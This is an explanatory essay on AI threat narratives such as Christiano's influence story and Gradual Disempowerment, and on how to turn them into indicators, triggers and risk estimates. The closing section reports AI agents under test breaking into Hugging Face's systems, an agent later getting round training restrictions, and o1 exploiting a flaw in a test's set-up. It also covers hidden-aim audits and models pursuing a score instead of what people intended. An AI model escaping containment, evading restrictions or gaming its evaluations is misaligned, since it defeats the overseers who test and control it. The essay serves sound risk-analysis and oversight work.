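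In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as possible. Together, these guesses imply roughly a 10–20% chance of failure if every failure were that bad, and a higher chance if some were milder. But the estimate covers every way alignment could fail, so it isn't a probability for either story.

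Some steps in the stories can be checked long before the ending. Statisticians already compare the crimes that police record with those that people mention in household surveys. The third step of the measurement story would look real if the gap between the two counts grew in police forces that relied on AI but not in similar forces without it. A gap that stayed the same for years while AI took over more police work would count against it.

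Christiano argues that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they, or their tools, understand more than the systems they are checking. Researchers could test this part of the influence story by giving a model a hidden aim and asking another team to find it. The argument would be much weaker if auditors kept finding hidden aims in models more capable than their tools, and stronger if they failed. However, an aim that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that develops in training.

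### "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI systems conspire to seize power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep taxpayers content. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, these reasons to serve people would disappear.

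In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to happen as follows:

1. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI and then to let AI make business decisions, because companies that keep people in charge fall behind.
2. People and companies stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Households have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what households want.
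4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich through investments or government payments but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, people eventually can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" and write that it could plausibly lead to human extinction. A reader can't tell whether "substantial" means 5% or 50%, the same problem that the joint chiefs' "fair chance" caused in 1961.

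They give two figures that anyone can track. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP. A steady labour share in 2030 would be weak evidence by itself, because they don't claim that AI will have replaced most workers by then. But if AI could do most office work more cheaply than people for ten years and labour still received about 60%, that would be strong evidence against their account of the economy. Strong economic growth would not count against them, because they expect it in the milder outcome too.

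It is harder to test whether people who lose their economic role also lose their political power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states are a rough comparison, since many depend on oil revenue and are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. Its example suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are already strong when it arrives. But oil states can't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed its people as workers, soldiers or officials.

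*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a similar scenario into a flowchart, in which more capable AI is used more widely, people lose their jobs as a result, and without jobs they can't afford to live. This version is easier to check and points to a clear remedy, making sure that people can meet their needs without a job. But it leaves out how companies, governments and culture influence one another, and that influence is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would adopt such a remedy.

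### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual decline are unlikely to unfold as written because hardly anyone in them fights back. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. He makes the same complaint about Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In the history of technology, he argues, people have also organised, resisted and changed course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

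Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the change and stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because those who resist would lose out to those who don't. Christiano expects populist demands for reform, but thinks that countries that seriously slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right that these writers mostly assume resistance fails, but wrong if he means that nobody has considered it. Their assumption would look weak if several large countries kept AI out of their courts or schools for ten years without falling behind, and strong if competition led each of them to relax its rules after a few years.

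Jedlička instead proposes a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of very powerful AI cause a sudden break in society. His account is even harder to contradict than those he criticises, because he says the future may branch, reverse or jump.

Critics often say that such narratives can fit any event, and Christiano's stories are open to this criticism. He expects no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. He also thinks society may see no medium-sized accidents if it deals well with small ones, so both a run of accidents and a quiet decade would fit the influence story. In *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, a summary of the debate about the post, Ben Pace (2020) reports a suggestion that the mechanisms are general enough to be at work already. Readers also disagreed about what the stories described. Pace had called the influence story "failure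 by enemy action", and several people objected that this sounded like an attack by humans, when Christiano meant AI systems that developers had trained by accident.

Defenders can fairly reply that individual steps are easier to test than the whole story, as the crime survey and the labour share show. But if a quiet decade can't count against the influence story, a series of accidents can't count much in its favour. Someone who cites each new accident as confirmation should be able to name a step that the accident tests.

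### Five scenarios from nine uncertainties

Christiano and Kulveit each follow one danger through to its outcome. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, instead tried to show policymakers the range of possible futures. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, each with a yes-or-no definition.

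| Uncertainty | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful AI agents | They reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can at least triple the speed of AI research |
| Guardrails against misuse | They prevent misuse on the scale of, for example, a million deaths |
| Scalable alignment | A method keeps AI to its developers' goals even when people can't judge its work |
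| Narrow American lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with over 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects, for example with over $10 billion each |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, accept binding limits |

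Nine yes-or-no factors allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at two or three factors at a time and discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out a US–China race without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without that automation. The four rules the team describes would leave 210 combinations. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, so each story represented roughly 20 of them, and the grouping probably mattered more than the rules.

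The team then wrote the stories year by year and asked 20 experts for comments. Some experts objected that an arms race need not end in open conflict, so the team added an ending in which the rival powers stay hostile for years. The finished set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. They range from Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits, to Take-off, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

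A systematic method can still leave gaps. The team dropped futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that such futures are unlikely. A minister who reads all ten endings might therefore conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster. Another rule excludes futures that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, defined as "less than a year ahead", unless there is a safety agreement. Read literally, this also removes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, because an American company that is behind is also "less than a year ahead". The team also left public backlash out of its nine factors because it mainly affects the others. Protests break out in one ending, but Jedlička would want stories that begin with them.

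Although the scenarios aren't forecasts, events can make some more plausible than others. The Centre estimated that by the end of 2025 the best score on RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, would be 1.21 in Take-off but at most about 1 in Plateau. The actual score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI. This is modest evidence against Plateau, whose main claim is that progress stalls in 2026 and 2027. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre recommends pairing scenarios with specific numerical projections.

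*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five stories. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each, so a reader can ask only how much of each story is coming true, and can't sensibly divide 100% probability among the five.

### Attention without a probability

A threat narrative can be useful even to someone who has no idea how likely it is, because it can suggest an explanation she hadn't considered. Suppose reported crime falls by a fifth after a city's police start using AI to handle complaints. The mayor assumes there is less crime. After reading Christiano, she realises that the system may be discouraging people from complaining.

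She can also use the story to decide what data to collect. For example, she can ask a sample of households whether they have been victims of crime. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the system is suppressing complaints, and the survey finds that as many people are victims as before. If that result is 20 times as likely when the system is suppressing complaints as when it isn't, her odds rise from 2/98 to 40/98, which is a 29% chance. If she had never thought of the explanation, she would probably not have ordered the survey.

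A narrative can also test a policy. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already acting in their own best interests, given what everyone else is doing.

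Testing a policy against a scenario can show which danger the policy is meant for. One example is the proposal to make AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its Agent-4 system to speed up research 50-fold without knowing whether the system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, so liability doesn't solve the scenario's main problem. The project accepts that liability might still help against criminals who misuse AI, or as one part of a larger package.

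The project says it changed its current policy priorities after writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the project noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. This led it to change its priorities and to add, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology.

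Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two good objections. One reader argued that the equilibrium question fails when leaders act on ego or whim. A member of the project replied that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author gives a reason to expect it, but that a plan is weaker if it needs a major player to act against its interests. Another reader pointed out that a story can rest on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause. The method doesn't automatically reveal this assumption, so writers should also ask who gives each order and why anyone would obey.

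A policy that passes has met only a minimum standard. The project compares it with a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but which isn't enough to win one. The writer of the story can also make almost any policy succeed by choosing convenient events. The test is harder to pass if a critic of the policy decides what happens next.

If governments ignored *AI 2040*, the project's plan for delaying superintelligence, that would not show that the delay would fail. The delay would look unworkable if the American and Chinese governments agreed to it and one of them secretly built superintelligence anyway, or if engineers found that no inspection could detect such cheating. Repeated refusals to negotiate would suggest only that the plan is unrealistic. Its authors expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. Even a good plan will no longer be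 useful if nobody has started it by then.

### How to judge a scenario that isn't a forecast

A reader can first check whether a narrative explains why each step leads to the next. Kulveit and colleagues do this well for the economy by explaining what companies gain from replacing workers. Christiano explains less well how a cascade of failures would spread, and commenters have complained that his post has little concrete detail.

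A set of scenarios is also more useful if it covers futures that would require different decisions. Ten scenarios that all call for the same policy are little better than one. Experts from outside the team can help most with this, as they did when they distinguished a long rivalry from a war.

There is little evidence that anyone watched or decided something different because of these scenarios, which is the most important test of their value as guides to attention. The AI Futures Project reports that it changed its own plan, but it was testing its own method. Many later posts link to *What failure looks like*, and one reviewer called the influence story a good description of what he or she was trying to prevent. These responses show that the scenario influenced how researchers think, but not that they collected different data or made better decisions. An organisation could test for such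 effects by listing what it monitors and plans to do before its staff read a scenario, then comparing its list a year later with that of a similar organisation that didn't use one.

Another approach is to ask people to rate how plausible and how severe a scenario is. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tested whether a language model could replace human raters. Their scenarios were short stories by GPT-4 about the harm that AI might do through the media in about five years. They adjusted the rating model's instructions using 234 stories that members of the public had already rated. For the final test, 109 Americans rated 18 stories about political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

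The ratings of the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 18 stories, these figures are imprecise. The true correlation for plausibility could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85.

The people barely agreed with one another. On the 234 earlier stories, their agreement averaged 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement. The model can still match a group's average opinion, because individual differences partly cancel out when many people rate each story. But an average of such scattered opinions is a poor guide to how likely a story is. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and nobody yet knows whether the stories will come true. Their results also concern harms in the media and may not carry over to human extinction.

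Barnett and colleagues used the ratings for a large-scale form of scenario scrutiny. A model rewrote each story as if certain policies were in force, and o3-mini rated how much this reduced the harm. When packages were scored only on harm reduction, one of the best against sensationalism contained 12 of 26 possible measures, and experts considered four of those 12 impossible for legal or technical reasons. A model can easily write a story in which an illegal policy works. The method is better for finding policies worth a closer look than for deciding whether they would succeed, and Barnett and colleagues recommend it only for the first purpose.

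### What deserves watching

Vivid stories may draw attention away from dull dangers. If a government's analysts spend the year on robot armies, they may neglect faulty software in hospitals. The AI Futures Project admits that writing a detailed scenario can make the writers overestimate how likely it is. It suggests writing several with different starting points, but this helps only if some of them are about dull dangers.

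Christiano and Kulveit can reply that they wrote partly to correct this bias. Both wanted people to take misleading statistics and a falling labour share as seriously as a sudden AI takeover, which is much more dramatic. Nobody has measured whether they succeeded. An agency could check its own balance by listing the hours its staff spent on each danger in the past year and asking whether it can defend the differences.

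Critics also say that deciding what to watch implies a judgement about probability. They are right, since nobody can watch everything. The Centre for Future Generations decided not to give its scenarios likelihoods, but it had already thrown out combinations it found implausible.

The judgement can often be very rough, though. Suppose the mayor's household survey costs $2 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm if AI were hiding crime. It is worth paying for if the chance of this in any year is above 0.2%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both support it. Now suppose that slowing AI adoption throughout the economy would cost $200 billion and prevent $1 trillion of harm if Kulveit and colleagues were right. That would be worthwhile only if the chance of their being right were above 20%, so the same two people would disagree. A threat narrative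 can justify the survey without a probability, but anyone who wants to slow AI adoption throughout the economy has to say how likely the harm is.

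## From a narrative to indicators, triggers and risk estimates

Someone who decides that a threat narrative deserves watching, like the mayor with her household survey, still has to settle what to measure and what to do if the measurement changes. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Write out the causal links, from the event that starts the story to the harm that ends it.
2. Choose something observable for each link.
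3. Estimate how often each observation would appear if the narrative were true, and how often if it were false.
4. Fix a trigger.
5. Attach a response to the trigger, and decide who will carry it out.
6. Set a date for reviewing the earlier steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a regional health authority has heard that AI will soon let criminals with little skill break into hospital computers, which now takes an experienced gang. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, advise anyone writing out such a story to name the hazard that starts it, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might stop it, and the final harm. The authority's version might look like this:

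| Link | What the authority could observe |
|---|---|
| An AI system can carry out a whole break-in by itself | Results of independent hacking tests |
| Criminals get hold of such a system | Offers on criminal forums that the police monitor |
| Beginners start breaking into hospitals | Investigators' findings after each break-in |
| The hospitals' defences fail | Share of attempted break-ins that reach patient records |
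| Hospitals lose their computers for days and patients suffer | Cancelled operations, ambulances sent elsewhere |

The early links give the authority more time to respond, but they are weaker evidence that the harm will follow. An indicator is no longer needed once hospitals are turning ambulances away, because the harm is already obvious.

The authority gives the narrative a 10% chance of coming true within three years and compares two indicators. One is that investigators attribute at least three break-ins in a year to beginners. The other is that the total number of attacks on hospitals rises. With invented figures, the comparison looks like this:

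| | Beginners carry out three break-ins | Attacks on hospitals rise |
|---|---|---|
| Appears if the narrative is true | 80% | 80% |
| Appears if the narrative is false | 20% | 60% |
| Narrative's probability if the indicator appears | 31% | 13% |
| Narrative's probability if it does not | 3% | 5% |

The 31% is 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20), and the 13% comes from replacing 0.20 with 0.60. Both indicators would catch the same share of true cases, but a rise in attacks is much less informative because criminals might attack hospitals more often for many other reasons.

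The authority could keep copies of patient records offline and train wards to work on paper. These measures cost $1 million and avert an expected loss of $5 million if the narrative is true, so they are worth paying for once the narrative's probability exceeds 20%. The authority should therefore act if beginners carry out three break-ins, but not if attacks merely become more common.

The estimates needn't be exact. The break-ins by beginners would justify the precaution as long as they appeared in fewer than about 36% of the cases where the narrative is false, so someone who is unsure whether the figure is 10% or 30% can still decide.

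Even the better indicator would mostly give false alarms. In 100 regions like this one, it would appear in 26, and the narrative would be false in 18 of those. It still makes sense to act on it because the precaution is cheap. With no indicator, the authority would do nothing and expect to lose $500,000. If it acts only when the indicator appears, it can expect to spend $260,000 on precautions and lose $100,000 in the cases the indicator misses. The indicator is therefore worth up to $140,000. Counting attacks is worth nothing for this decision because neither result would change what the authority does.

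The authority should write down the trigger and the response before the data come in. Otherwise a director who dislikes the expense can argue that the third break-in didn't count. At the review, the authority should check whether its 20% estimate still holds. If experienced gangs also start using AI, investigators may find it harder to tell them from beginners, and false alarms will become more common.

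### Warning in intelligence work

Intelligence services have used indicators in this way since the early Cold War, when American and British analysts kept lists of what the Soviet Union would probably do before an attack. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades in American warning intelligence, wrote a standard handbook on the subject, *Anticipating Surprise*. She treated these lists as an aid to judgement, not a substitute for it.

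A good indicator is one that is unlikely to appear unless the predicted event is coming. Russia massed troops near Ukraine's border in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew many of them, so a second build-up that autumn did not prove that an invasion was coming. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. An army on exercise needs little blood, and blood does not keep for long. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report, but Russia invaded four weeks later.

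Analysts can also see the signs and explain them away. In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather but assumed Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. It interpreted the Egyptian movements as an exercise. Israel had also raised its alert that spring over a war that did not come, so the head of military intelligence seemed to have been right to doubt that warning. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

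A bad list of indicators can cause false alarms. In 1981 the KGB began a programme called RYAN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Its officers in London had to count the lit windows of government buildings at night and look out for blood drives. Civil servants work late in peacetime too, so the Soviet leaders could learn hardly anything about the risk of war from lit windows. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

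False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any year, and an indicator appears before 90% of attacks and in 5% of quiet years. Only about 15% of its alarms would be followed by an attack. Analysts can choose a stricter trigger, but then they will miss more attacks.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often warning systems succeed, because governments hold public inquiries into disasters like the one in 1973, while many successes and false alarms stay secret.

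### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a single date to plan around. Officials would then ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. An official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether anything she does would change that probability, so Sarma and colleagues also want conditional forecasts for different policies.

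They suggest that governments set triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without human help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require officials to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

Yet Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and topped benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single achievement has changed policy dramatically. They say that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that experts disagree about what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

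This is consistent with their triggers, which start a review rather than a policy. But governments may have done so little about AI's past achievements partly because they had never promised to do anything, and a trigger that leads only to a meeting is easy to ignore. Committing in advance seems better for a cheap and reversible measure, such as the hospitals' backups, but a compulsory review with a deadline is more realistic for something as expensive as halting AI development.

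Sarma and colleagues would match each response to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrations of what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, if governments have already built the system to deliver it. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts.

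They also point out that the harms of preparing too much are easy to miss. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. The threshold calculation should include these harms. If the health authority's precaution cost $2 million with them included, the threshold would be 40%, and even three break-ins by beginners would not justify it.

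Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted the review. RAND's researchers found and corrected invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims in the drafts. They saw no sign of systematic bias in the errors, but the review assesses the progress of the same three companies, so its account of where the indicators stand is worth checking against other sources.

### Where the indicators stand

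It is hard to say whether AI has reached the software trigger of a two-week project, which is about 80 hours of work. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at a 50% success rate, and said that its own test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Applying Redwood Research's estimate to the 16 hours gives 320 hours, or eight working weeks, for software tasks that are easy to check, which is well past the trigger. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it gives five to eight hours. Using this trigger will require specifying the kind of project and the success rate.

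The research trigger has the same problem. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The first figure is above RAND's 50% threshold and the second is below it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%.

Sarma and colleagues list five areas to monitor. The table compares their account of early 2026 with the position that autumn.

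| Area | Early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues | Autumn 2026 | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reasoning | Well below experts on FrontierMath | 94% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, though OpenAI funded the test |
| Automation of AI research | Researchers reportedly more productive, but people choose the direction | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's work | Mostly the companies |
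| Economic value | Some workers more productive, no visible effect on the whole economy | Still no large effect on GDP or employment | Statistics offices and academics |
| Computing power | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Companies have raised their spending plans | Company accounts and outside estimates |
| Dangerous abilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "critical" | Companies and government institutes |

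The entry for FrontierMath was out of date within months, so a yearly review would be too slow for some of these indicators. Sarma and colleagues suggest following several of them continuously, as financial traders do. Even an outside test may not be fully independent. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this until the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

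People who fear an intelligence explosion care most about the automation of AI research, which is also the indicator that outsiders are least able to check. The best evidence would be companies' internal records, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how often they fail. Sarma and colleagues worry that companies exaggerate AI's contribution. A company that fears regulation might also play it down, so the published figures could be too high or too low. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies record the data in a standard form and share it with regulators or a trusted group. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic were a step in that direction.

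### Estimating the risk of a whole scenario

The health authority could get its starting figure of 10% from *risk modelling*, which Touzet and colleagues define as building a scenario and then estimating how likely and how harmful it is. Most of them work at the non-profit SaferAI. They think both steps are needed, because estimates made without scenarios miss important dangers and a scenario alone can't help anyone weigh benefits against drawbacks.

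They describe a simple formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies three probabilities. For the hospitals, the calculation might be:

- an 80% chance that AI can carry out a break-in by itself within three years;
- a 50% chance that criminals use it against hospitals, if it can;
- a 25% chance that this causes serious harm, if they do.

The product is 10%. An *event tree* extends this method by starting from one event and branching at each point where a safeguard works or fails. A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The smallest combinations show where one extra safeguard would help most.

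Such calculations go wrong when they treat related events as independent. If a hospital has two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail at once 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same software, so that when one fails the other fails 60% of the time, both will fail at once 6% of the time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of hackers who learn from their first hundred failed attempts, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. They recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on the others and that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

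AI companies mostly publish scores for what their models can do. Touzet and colleagues call these scores inputs to a risk model, because they leave out who would misuse the AI model, against whom and with what success. To fill that gap, Murray showed cybersecurity experts the hardest tasks an AI model could solve and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack.

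*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a fuller procedure to nine scenarios. For each one, the researchers estimated the risk with little or no AI, using case studies and data on past attacks. They then chose indicators of how much AI would help the attackers and linked each indicator to the relevant parts of the scenario. Nine experts estimated the size of the effect in a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's reasoning and revise their answers. The researchers also used language models to generate estimates, which one expert checked for implausible figures.

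Only one expert reviewed each scenario's baseline. A single expert can catch an absurd estimate but may share a bias that affects all the estimates. The method also has the advantage of starting from human hackers, whose past attacks are on record. There is no such record of AI systems taking power from people.

Fault trees and event trees have a long history in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have data on how often pumps and valves fail. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of those industries' safety gains, though its effect is hard to separate from that of better engineering. They say AI risk modelling is still in its infancy. Researchers have shown that they can produce numbers for AI scenarios, but not yet that the numbers are accurate. They could start by testing the links in a scenario whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, they could use a model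 of hospital attacks to predict how many break-ins investigators will attribute to beginners next year, then compare its Brier score with that of forecasters who had no model.

Touzet and colleagues also sketch how a regulator might use the results. AI developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and the regulator would allow a product only if the estimated risk was below a limit set in advance. They leave the limit to policymakers. They note that nuclear power, aviation, finance and the other industries they studied require firm guarantees against the worst events as well as probability estimates. Developers can't give such guarantees for today's AI systems, because nobody understands well enough how they work.

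### "Dark Speculation"

A risk model can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry that analysts take the worst event so far as the worst that could happen. They propose a permanent process for imagining catastrophes and estimating what each would cost:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how large the losses would be.
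3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that really happen.
4. The agency combines the figures into an estimate of the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The precedent is American terrorism insurance, where the government sends insurers an invented attack and asks what they would lose. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers have to estimate only their losses, which they can do because they know which buildings and workers they cover. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for a probability, but underwriters have much less to base that on.

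Their mathematical model multiplies how often a catastrophe happens by its average cost. A $20 billion catastrophe that happens once a century costs $200 million a year on average. If an analyst who never speculates would notice only a quarter of such dangers, she will underestimate the yearly cost by $150 million.

Carpenter and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that speculation improves estimates, but the main version of their proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The experiments on imagined futures suggest that a vivid story makes people overestimate its probability. If so, more stories could make the total estimate worse. To address overanxious estimates, Carpenter and colleagues propose keeping the storytellers separate from the underwriters, who can then give a frightening story a low probability. That should help, but the underwriters could still be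 persuaded by someone else's story.

A very detailed story also makes it unclear what the probability refers to. The chance of a bomb on that corner in Atlanta on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, while the chance of a radioactive bomb in some American city is not. Unless underwriters know which similar events a story represents, they might leave some out and count others twice.

The most practical idea in *Dark Speculation* is that a story should include a step at which somebody could have changed the outcome. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for help with a chemical weapon. The company could watch for such requests, and the security services could respond by checking laboratories, so the story includes an indicator and a response as well as a danger. Publishing it might give criminals ideas, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, partly so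 that a hostile AI system can't learn what people are prepared for.

Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the process, and say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it. A small trial would take few resources. Half of a group of underwriters could read a detailed story about an event that might happen within a year, while the other half read a one-line description of the same event. After twenty or thirty such events, comparing the two groups' scores would begin to show whether the detail helped.

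### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI 2027* had described something similar in advance, with OpenBrain's safety team finding that Agent-2 could break into other computers and hide copies of itself there if it ever escaped. In September 2024, OpenAI had reported a minor real case in which its o1 model got round a fault in a hacking test by using a weakness in the test's set-up.

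The published indicators were poorly suited to detecting the breach. RAND's list includes how well AI performs on hacking tests, but a test score doesn't show whether an agent has left the test environment. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown came closer, though a break-in at another company would not answer it. A more useful indicator would have been an AI system reaching any computer that its testers had not assigned to it. That could have triggered a stop to all similar tests until outsiders had checked that they were properly isolated.

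Such an indicator would still have depended on somebody noticing the attack. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing about the attack while it was under way.

An indicator's absence is less reassuring when detection is poor. Suppose investigators in the hospital example notice only half the cases in which beginners reach three break-ins. The indicator would then appear 40% of the time if the narrative is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If it appears, the narrative's probability still rises to 31%. If it does not, the probability falls only to 7%, compared with 3% when investigators notice every case.

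After the breach, OpenAI contained the agents and paused part of its training for two weeks, and METR and Redwood Research published reports on what had happened. OpenAI had not publicly committed beforehand to pausing after such an event. The first response evidently had not fixed the problem, because in September an agent got around the restrictions on another training run. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models more widely.

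The breach is strong evidence that companies can fail to contain AI agents during tests, but weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take power. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which fits Christiano's worry about systems that pursue a measure instead of what people want. But someone who sees AI as a normal technology could also have expected capable hacking software to escape a badly isolated test.
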